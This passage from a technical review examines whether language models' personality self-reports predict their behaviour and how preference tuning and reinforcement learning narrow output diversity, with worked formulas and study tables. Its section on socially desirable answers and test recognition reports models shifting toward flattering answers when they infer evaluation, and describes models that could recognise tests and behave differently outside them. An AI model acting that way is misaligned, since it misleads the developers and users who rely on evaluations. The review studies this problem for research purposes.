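About 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, well above the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance, although repeated outputs from the same models may have inflated the count. But only 52 per cent of the significant associations ran in the direction found in research on people, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. A model's description of itself as self-controlled therefore did little to predict whether it would take more or fewer risks.

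In a third experiment, the researchers instructed the models to adopt an agreeable persona, then used logistic regression to estimate how well a model's scores predicted whether it had been given the persona. In the headline results, the coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so each standard deviation increase multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The results depended on how the persona was written. Across three versions, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one estimate was significant. Even 0.32 multiplies the odds by only about 1.4, so the effect on behaviour was small and inconsistent, though perhaps not zero.

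The link between traits and tasks may also appear weak because tuning makes self-reports more stable. Han and colleagues fitted regressions to individual models, and these can detect a link only if a model's self-reports vary between runs. Comparisons between models avoid this problem, provided that the models' self-reports differ.

### Comparisons between models

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) measured both reliability and validity. They gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then repeated the tests with reworded statements, with the answer options in reverse order, and with a question mark instead of a colon at the end of the prompt. With reworded statements, most models were about as consistent as 150 people who took the same tests. Most also kept at least three quarters of their answers when the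 punctuation changed. Reversing the options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, gave the same answer to only 19 per cent of the sexism items.

Three correlations between the tests gave convergent evidence in the direction that theory predicts, but none was statistically significant. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47. With 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test.

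Jung and colleagues tested ecological validity, their term for whether test scores predict behaviour, by having the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. Test scores had weak positive or negative correlations with behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to behave in a more biased way. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but described female candidates with many words about warmth and kindness, a stereotype that can hurt women's chances of being hired. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. However, they used only one task per quality, and a count of stereotyped words is an imperfect measure of sexism.

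These tests were all written for people, so they may measure the wrong qualities in language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) addresses that objection with 300 new items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five scales with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, and the models' scores were nearly the same from run to run. Contreras also collected 2,500 responses to everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of them for the same five qualities.

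The self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. Noise in the ratings does not explain this, since they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Guardedness was the trait people rated most reliably, yet self-reported guardedness correlated with their ratings at −0.14. Verbosity was a partial exception at 0.40, but the interval included zero and the self-reports did not predict how many words a model wrote.

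In Contreras's results, when other language models judged how responsive the 25 models were to users, their ratings correlated with the self-reports at 0.53, while human ratings correlated with the self-reports at 0.18. A developer who relied on model judges alone would have considered the responsiveness scale well supported.

Self-reports can fail to predict behaviour even when the behaviour is stable, as Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They turned questionnaire statements into about 2,300 realistic requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action, and sampled 20 responses per request from 25 models. A model's responses usually recommended the same action, with average agreement above 91 per cent even on dilemmas that divided people evenly. Instructions to commit to one action probably raised that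 figure. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These measures are not strictly comparable, because the rate of impulsive advice depends on how the scenarios are written. But the self-reports also often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice than others.

### How much of a score comes from the prompt

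A stable questionnaire score may partly reflect the questionnaire's format. Schwager and colleagues estimated the format's effect in their 13 small open models. For each personality item and each of five personas, they wrote 625 prompts by combining five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the item's wording and the answer labels, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. They then measured how far the model's probabilities for the five answers shifted between prompts meant to be equivalent. Each model's average shift was between 0.50 and 1.05 points on a five-point scale. In most models, changing the task instruction and the answer labels had more effect than rewording the persona or the item.

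To compare these effects with that of the persona, which was the only thing that should have mattered, Schwager and colleagues calculated

artefact share = variation explained by the four irrelevant parts / (that variation + variation explained by the persona)

If the persona explained 30 per cent of the variation and each of the four irrelevant parts explained 10 per cent, the artefact share would be 40/70, or 57 per cent. The actual share was above half for most items in most models. The persona mattered more in larger models, but the artefact share still exceeded half for some items at 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

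Personality questionnaires may not fail to this extent in every model. The formula compares four sources of irrelevant variation with only one relevant source. The personas briefly described people's jobs and hobbies, and may have contained little about the traits in question. Some versions were not equivalent. For example, one persona sometimes procrastinates on financial reviews but has "financial struggles" in a rewording. This probably had little effect on the totals, because the persona's wording was among the least influential parts. The study also included no large commercial models or human comparison group.

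### Evidence that self-reports can be valid

The negative results could plausibly reflect weak models and badly chosen questions. Jung and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Serapio-García and others which found that a personality test was reliable and valid for 8 of 18 models. *ActTraitBench* summarises earlier findings that larger models have higher internal consistency and construct validity. In *The Personality Illusion*, associations ran in the expected direction 64 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, compared with 43 to 50 per cent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. The Big Five traits are also a difficult test, because even in people they rarely correlate above 0.20 with specific behaviour.

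*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, replaced broad traits with questions about the behaviour itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. Each of 11 models answered under 54 combinations of temperature, random seed, system prompt and questionnaire version. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, self-reports correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, similar to the figure for people. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions.

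However, a model's stated intention remains in the conversation, and the model may act to be consistent with it. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore also put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The table shows how strongly self-reports correlated with behaviour in each arrangement. It also shows how strongly self-reports in one arrangement correlated with self-reports in the other, and the same for behaviour.

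| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Stability of self-reports | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For honesty, most of the link remained, which is the best evidence here that a well-targeted self-report can be informative. For sycophancy, the link disappeared, although the self-reports remained fairly stable. For implicit bias, both the self-reports and the behaviour were stable, but a stronger stated intention to avoid bias was associated with more stereotyped responses. Kocielnik and colleagues expected a negative link based on research on people, but anyone who took the self-reports at face value would predict the wrong direction.

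Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall link between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. For Qwen 235B, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Qwen 235B was also the only model in *The Personality Illusion* whose results were clearly better than chance. Even if self-reports were useless and the models' results were independent, at least one of 12 models would do that well about 26 per cent of the time. Several large models had higher figures, which makes luck a less complete explanation, but the follow-up did not confirm the most impressive result.

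The favourable studies also tested something different from the unfavourable ones. Serapio-García and colleagues created a sample of respondents by adding descriptions of different people to the prompt. That design can show whether a questionnaire detects differences that the descriptions introduced, but not whether the model has a trait when nobody assigns it one. The follow-up's correlations show whether changing settings in a way that alters a model's self-report also alters its behaviour. They do not show whether a model that reports more honesty than its competitors is more honest, which is the kind of comparison Contreras made. Other measures might still predict behaviour better. Lin cites a study that measured models' positive or negative leanings indirectly, through their responses to 5,000 neutral words, and found correlations above 0.85 with the sentiment of the texts the models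 wrote.

### Socially desirable answers and test recognition

Most personality items have an answer that makes the respondent look good. If preference tuning trains a model to favour such answers, its scores will settle near the desirable end of each scale whatever the temperature or the wording of the prompt. Lin points out that this bias can reduce variance and raise the correlations between items, which makes a questionnaire look more coherent. The tuned models in *The Personality Illusion* partly fit this pattern, since they were more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models. Agreeableness fits less well because its scores rose without becoming significantly less variable.

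*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) measured how easily models can produce a flattering profile. Nine models played 50 invented people with known personalities and answered once under instructions to be honest and once under instructions to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the second instruction shifted scores significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead had to choose which of two almost equally desirable statements about different traits fitted better, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The paired format recovered the invented personalities somewhat less accurately, perhaps partly because it collected 30 answers instead of 60.

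The experiment shows that rating scales are easy to distort on request, but not how much models distort them without being asked. *The Personality Trap* (2026) gives some evidence of unprompted distortion, describing work by Salecha and colleagues in which models moved towards desirable answers once they could infer that someone was evaluating them. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, according to *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026), so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

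Giving socially desirable answers and recognising tests are separate causes of stable scores. A model that describes itself in the same flattering terms everywhere would also give stable answers in ordinary use, though they might be false. A model that recognises tests may answer differently outside them. If an intervention made a model better at recognising the honesty test, its scores could rise and vary less while its conversations with users stayed the same. Repeating the test would not expose this, because the model could recognise it every time. The developer would need to compare the scores with the model's answers to requests that look like ordinary use.

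## How preference tuning narrows a model's outputs

Tuned models usually give less varied answers than their base models, as Han and colleagues found with personality questionnaires. Researchers have proposed several causes, most of which affect good and bad answers alike.

### Origin of the term

A mode is a peak in a probability distribution. The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, an earlier kind of image generator, which often reproduced only a few of the peaks in their training data. In 2022 a researcher writing as janus popularised it for language models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100, whereas an older base model spread its probability over many numbers. The tuned model also often replied that there was no simple answer when asked whether bugs are real.

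janus attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but later learned that OpenAI had not trained the model that way. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human demonstrations and on model outputs to which raters had given the top score. A reply then tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This model did not settle on 97, and on one prompt the base model had the lowest entropy of all. The reply saw no strong reason why reinforcement learning should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning. It relied on a handful of prompts that mostly asked for a number, so it says little about stories or advice. But later work supports the broader point that several kinds of training narrow a model's outputs.

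### The optimum of preference tuning

Besides rewarding high-scoring answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, typically the version from before this stage. The training maximises

J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π(y) is the probability of answer y, R(y) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

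Without the KL penalty, a model maximises its reward by giving the highest-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this result is unavoidable when reward is the only objective.

With the penalty, the optimum follows from writing R(y) as β ln exp(R(y)/β) and putting everything under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β E_π[ln(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β)))]

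Dividing π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) by its sum over all answers, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, π*. The objective then becomes β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is never above zero, so J is highest when π equals π*:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) × exp((R(A) − R(B)) / β)

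Direct preference optimisation has the same optimum.

Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, the difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.405. If A and B are equally likely before tuning, the formula gives odds of 1.5 to the power 1/β in favour of A after tuning. With β = 1, the tuned model gives A 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model gives A 98 per cent of the time.

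*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the same result for two possible answers. Each answer's final probability is proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. The paper reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The table shows how often the tuned model would give the majority's answer if both answers were equally likely before tuning.

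| β | Raters split 51 to 49 | Raters split 60 to 40 | Raters split 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98.3% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98.2% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At the lowest β in that range, even a very slight preference among raters is enough to decide almost every answer. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. A writer with no strong preference would use both, but the tuned model would use one nearly all the time.

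The penalty is too small to protect B. When the model gives up one of two equally likely answers, the divergence rises from 0 to ln 2, or 0.69, which subtracts 0.069 points of reward when β is 0.1. Always giving A, instead of giving each answer half the time, raises the average reward by half of 0.405, or 0.20.

To test this explanation, Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts. One, weighted by α, rewards entropy, and the other, weighted by β, keeps answers close to the reference model's. The new optimum raises the raters' odds to the power 1/α, so the developer can choose how much to sharpen them. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the standard penalty and again with the split penalty, then asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The model tuned with the standard penalty kept reusing the name Dr. Amelia and the same family relationship.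 Raising its temperature to 1.4 added variety but also produced strings that were not words. The model tuned with the split penalty varied the names and relationships with much less damage to the text.

### Small gaps, ties and rare answers

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the optimum can have one peak or several with either form of the divergence, depending mainly on the size of β and on how the rewards compare with the reference probabilities. Researchers often attribute the narrowing to the penalty's "reverse" form, which is reputed to favor a single peak. According to the paper, this reputation comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, that cannot cover two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to cover many, so the narrowing depends on how many peaks the optimum has.

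When β is small, even a small difference in reward produces extreme odds. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

When two answers earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them, whatever the value of β. Mathematics training usually creates such ties, because every correct solution earns 1 and every wrong one earns 0. Suppose a reference model reaches the right answer by method A 30 per cent of the time and by method B 2 per cent of the time, and is wrong otherwise. Training with a small β removes nearly all the wrong answers and leaves A at about 94 per cent and B at about 6 per cent. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because one valid method dominates the outputs. But B is about three times as likely as before, and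 the fall in entropy comes entirely from removing errors.

When a rarer answer is better than a common one, β determines which the tuned model gives more often. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two are equally likely at a β of about 0.132, and the simulated model did switch from the common answer to the better one when β was lowered from 0.15 to 0.10. A strong penalty can therefore also make a model give mostly the worse answer, only because that answer was more likely under the reference model.

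GX-Chen and colleagues then changed the rewards so that the optimal distribution would have several peaks. For answers above a quality threshold, they replaced the usual reward with one that compensates exactly for how rare the answer is in the reference model. This small change improved the quality and diversity of solutions from both language models and models that generate molecules. They left the rest of the training algorithm unchanged, so the result supports their diagnosis.

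The formula also explains how a model can collapse even though no answer's probability reaches zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the reference model can give keeps some probability at the optimum, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct but sets no minimum for that probability. With raters split 80 to 20 and β = 0.1, the minority's answer would appear about once in a million samples. Even in the 60-to-40 example, the effective number of answers falls from 2 to 1.09, and someone who asked ten times would have an 84 per cent chance of never seeing B.

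### Raters' liking for typical text

Equally good answers would keep their original odds if raters scored them equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters don't, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

R(y) = U(y) + w ln π_ref(y)

where U(y) is the answer's real usefulness and w is the weight that raters give to typicality. The base model's own probability for the text serves as the measure of how typical it is. Substituting this reward into the optimum gives

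π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + w/β) exp(U(y)/β)

Among equally useful answers, tuning therefore raises the base model's odds to the power 1 + w/β, so the bias favours whichever answer was already most common. If the base model gives two such answers 60 and 40 per cent of the time, the first rises to 69 per cent when w equals β and to 88 per cent when w is four times β.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical answer, meaning the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability, tended to be rated more helpful. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 or 19 percentage points,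 depending on the base model.

This is good evidence that ratings and typicality are correlated, but weaker evidence that typicality causes higher ratings. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful. The estimated weight also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

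They also tested five base models on four preference datasets and found that the models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs. The test did not control for answer quality, and in one dataset GPT-4 made the choices instead of people.

Verbalized sampling, the remedy Zhang and colleagues propose, gives separate evidence about what tuning does to alternative answers. In their blog post, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all give the same pun when asked for a coffee joke. Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. With this method, a measure of how much jokes differed in meaning rose from 30.0 to 62.5, averaged over the models they tested. Most of that gain came from asking for several jokes, which raised the score to 58.8 even without probabilities. For poems and stories, asking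 for several answers without probabilities accounted for about 60 to 65 per cent of the gain.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers. Listing several answers may therefore matter more than having the model state their probabilities. Either way, the tuned models could still produce many of the alternatives that they almost never gave in response to the ordinary prompt. Zhang and colleagues estimate that verbalized sampling recovered 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity in creative writing.

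### Narrowing during reinforcement learning

The optimum describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how the probabilities move along the way when the model simply maximises its average reward. They define an answer's advantage, a, as its reward minus the current average reward, and show that the log-odds between answers i and j change at the rate

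d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The model learns only from the answers it samples, so the average update to an answer is its advantage (its reward minus the average reward) multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50 per cent of the time, another correct answer 30 per cent of the time and a wrong answer 20 per cent of the time. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and the wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. Their updates are 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common answer's lead grows even though both earn the same reward.

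Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a single answer is inevitable and that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure towards it, but their formula suggests a milder effect when answers are equally good. Once the probability of the wrong answer falls to 1 per cent, the correct answers have an advantage of only 0.01, so their odds relative to each other drift more slowly. If the developer keeps a KL penalty and trains the model to the optimum, the two correct answers return to the odds they had in the reference model. The rich-get-richer effect should therefore matter most when the penalty is weak or absent.

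In a simulation, Sinha and colleagues trained a model to move around a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. When they used GRPO, a popular algorithm for training reasoning models, the model ended up almost entirely in one region, even with a bonus for entropy. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome had occurred in the batch, the model visited all four regions, and its distance from the ideal distribution fell by about 90 per cent. The distance fell by only about 30 per cent on a four-dimensional grid.

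Language models trained on checkable tasks show a similar loss of entropy. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models on mathematics and code, with the KL penalty switched off. On average, 73 per cent of the entropy loss and 76 per cent of the improvement in performance occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. The remaining two thirds of training after step 800 added less than 7 per cent of the improvement. Performance followed entropy closely enough for one curve to describe each run:

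performance = b − a exp(H)

Here H is the average entropy of the next token, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and its training data. Since exp(H) is the effective number of options for the next token, performance rises linearly as that number falls, reaching a maximum of b − a when the number is one.

Cui and colleagues trace the loss of entropy to which tokens the training reinforces. Rewarding a token that was already likely lowers entropy, and rewarding a rare one raises it. Whether entropy falls depends on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage, which stayed mostly positive throughout training. They interpret the positive covariance early in training as a sign that the models' confident choices were often right, so strengthening them was safe. Later in training, continuing to strengthen them left the models with little ability to find other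 solutions. When they limited the updates for the tokens with the highest covariance, entropy stayed higher and the models did better on mathematics problems.

The fall in entropy thus accompanied most of the improvement and later helped to stop it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that entropy collapsed more severely in models whose confidence predicted their accuracy less well.

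### Narrow fine-tuning data

Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't optimize a reward, can narrow a model's outputs more simply, by training the model to imitate a dataset with little variety. This may explain the narrow outputs of text-davinci-002, since the top-rated outputs it was trained on are likely to be more uniform than ordinary text.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story on eight attributes, including its location, genre and main character's name, and the researchers computed the entropy of the labels to measure diversity. Diversity rose with model size among base models but fell among tuned models. Asking for several stories at once helped but did not close the gap between base and tuned models.

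The released versions of these models had also gone through preference tuning, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. (Intermediate versions, like those released for Olmo 3, let researchers separate the stages.) Springer and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned models themselves. The more closely a model fitted the fine-tuning data, the less diverse its stories were, and adding examples reduced diversity further. Larger models can fit the data more closely, which would explain why they lose more diversity.

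One remedy separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, each document begins with a short description of its topic and other features. During fine-tuning, the model still sees these descriptions but isn't trained to predict them, so fine-tuning doesn't narrow its range of topics. When the model answers a prompt, it first writes a description and then a response to match. For stories, this closed about 85 per cent of the gap in variety between a standard fine-tuned model and the base model at 2.5 billion parameters. Much of the lost variety in that experiment therefore came from copying the dataset's narrow range of content, which the model didn't need to do to learn to follow instructions.

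### Fewer branches and apparent stability

Because a model picks one token at a time, its possible answers form a branching tree. Yang and Holtzman (2025), in *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, measure how widely the tree spreads with a branching factor:

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

The branching factor is the effective number of next steps, in the same sense as the effective number of answers. Researchers estimated it for Llama 2 and Llama 3 models from 50 sampled outputs per prompt, on tasks ranging from exam questions to news and stories. Tuning affected it more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. Tuning divided the branching factor by 2 to 5 overall, and reduced it from about 12 to about 1.2 at the start of an answer. If those opening values lasted for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion effective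 continuations and the tuned model about 6.

The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer gets longer. Each token rules out some continuations, so even a base model becomes more predictable. Models that write long chains of reasoning reach their conclusions late in the text, where few branches remain. Yang and Holtzman believe this makes the models' final answers more stable across samples.

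They also suggest that tuning works partly by changing how answers begin. A base model can already produce predictable continuations, and opening words such as "Sure" lead to them. When they gave base models openings typical of tuned models, the branching factor dropped faster than after the base models' own openings. This fits the success of verbalized sampling, since a different request can lead the model to other continuations. However, the branching factor counts tokens, so it falls whether a model loses ideas or only ways of phrasing them.

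A low branching factor makes a model look stable when a developer changes the decoding settings, the rules for picking tokens. Suppose a base model is choosing between two tokens and gives the top one a probability of 60 per cent at temperature 1. That probability is 69 per cent at temperature 0.5 and 57 per cent at 1.5. A tuned model that gives the same token 99 per cent at temperature 1 gives it 99.99 per cent at 0.5 and 95.5 per cent at 1.5. Top-p, another common setting, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, the tuned model's top token is the only one left at any of these temperatures.

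Yang and Holtzman tested the effect on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. The table shows accuracy under a cautious setting and under unrestricted sampling. The last model is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write long chains of reasoning.

| Model | Temperature 0.6, p = 0.9 | Temperature 1, p = 1 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
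| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

The two 70B models were almost equally accurate under the cautious setting, so tuning had mainly kept random token choices from lowering accuracy. This is useful in practice, but it seems to work because the tuned model rarely departs from its most likely tokens. When Yang and Holtzman forced models to take an alternative to their top token partway through an answer, accuracy dropped sharply. A developer who varies the temperature and sees little change has learned that the distribution is concentrated, which can also be true of a model that is confidently wrong.

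### Errors and alternatives

At the optimum, an answer's probability depends on its reference probability and its reward, regardless of the reasons for that reward. Suppose a model gives four different answers to one scenario in the honesty test, each 25 per cent of the time, and raters prefer each of the first two to each of the other two 60 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, tuning raises the combined share of the first two from 50 to 98.3 per cent. Entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.78 nats, and the effective number of answers falls from 4 to 2.2.

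When preference tuning leaves a model with only one of three answers, a developer can't tell from the size of the fall in entropy which kind of answer disappeared. Entropy falls by the same amount whether the other two answers misled the user in a way some raters missed or were just as honest but blunter. The model has become more honest in the first case and has lost valid alternatives in the second.

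Disagreement among raters can likewise reflect either mistakes or real differences. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37 per cent of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this was probably random error. Where raters disagree by mistake, sharpening the odds works like a majority vote and cancels out the errors, which may be one reason their models did worse when they reduced the sharpening too far. But some raters disagree because they hold different views or need different things, and the majority vote overrides them too. Sharpening can also make a model worse at solving problems. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 60 per cent of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one method and 40 per cent use another. If a hard problem can be solved only by the second method, the tuned model may try the first every time and never solve it.

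## Telling removed errors from lost alternatives

Before judging whether an intervention removed errors or valid alternatives, a developer has to decide how much the answers to a prompt should vary, and in what ways. Two honest replies in the honesty test might differ in tone, how much doubt they express, or which facts they mention, and only some of those differences are worth keeping.

### How much variation a task calls for

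*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) studies functional diversity, the differences between answers that a user would consider meaningful for the task. It sorts tasks into eight categories, each with its own kind of functional diversity.

| Task | Example | What should vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
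| Several correct answers | Name a Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The option chosen |
| Problem with a checkable solution | Count the divisors of 196 | The method, but not the result |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach |
| Factual enquiry | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
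| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Creative elements such as plot or genre |
| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | The view or suggestion |

A model that always replies "Mexico" to the first two prompts is right every time and has zero entropy on both, which is ideal on the first prompt but is mode collapse on the second.

Jain and colleagues checked the taxonomy against the judgement of 22 people, who each looked at 105 pairs of answers from GPT-4o. Half decided whether a user would find the two answers meaningfully different, and the other half did the same with the taxonomy's definition provided. The majority verdicts of the two halves correlated at 0.90. Judge models given the definition correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the people who judged without it, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary.

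The judges' advantage was largest on questions with one correct answer, where embedding distance correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.43, probably because it counts rewordings of the same fact as differences. On creative writing, the correlation was 0.79, within the judges' range of 0.67 to 0.87. The study used only 15 pairs per category and excluded problems with a checkable solution because the participants lacked the mathematics. In two of the three methods for generating the pairs, the model was told to vary its answers in the ways the taxonomy describes, which may have made the differences easier to recognise.

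Under Dhingra's scheme, answers should converge in two contexts, factual and safety, and diverge in two others, user-facing and societal. Factual answers can still vary freely in their wording, and a model that knows a user's preferences should stay consistent with them even in conversation. A model fails in the societal context if, for example, it assumes that every unnamed person belongs to the majority group.

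The two schemes give different guidance on Dhingra's example of managing severe chronic pain. In the taxonomy of Jain and colleagues, the question is a request for advice, so the answers should offer different views. If a developer applied that rule to whole answers, a model would score well for giving contradictory maximum doses. Dhingra's contexts avoid this problem because several can apply to one answer, but the taxonomy is more specific about what to count. A developer can combine the two by splitting each answer into parts and choosing a row of the table for each. Doses would then fall under "one correct answer" and treatments under "advice or opinion".

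Variety can also appear within answers rather than between them. If a tuned model lists medication, physiotherapy and psychological therapy every time, its answers may vary much less than before, almost not at all, even though each user sees more options. Dhingra notes that current models tend to write such all-in-one answers. A developer should therefore count the treatments in each answer as well as compare answers.

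### What Olmo 3 lost at each stage

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined what training removes by comparing 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of the open Olmo 3 models, each with 7 billion parameters. The 15 test tasks ranged from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested opinions. They drew 16 answers per prompt from each checkpoint at temperature 0.6, and measured diversity mainly by the mean embedding distance between the answers.

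The checkpoints are the base model and its descendants in three lines of training. The Think line starts with supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions, with reasoning, that two other models wrote. It then goes through direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line goes through the same stages, but its data comes from a wider range of sources and leaves out the reasoning. The RL-Zero models go through only reinforcement learning. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

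| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line regained diversity during fine-tuning, despite its figure of −38. It started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had kept only 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and fine-tuning raised this to 62 per cent. Fine-tuning can therefore widen the range of a model's outputs as well as narrow it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's steep loss to its reliance on two teachers and advise developers to use more. That explanation is plausible, but the Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added other kinds of task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

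The averages also hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, preference tuning removed 63 points of diversity on CRUXEval, where models predict the output of code, but added 21 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Reinforcement learning then removed 37 points there.

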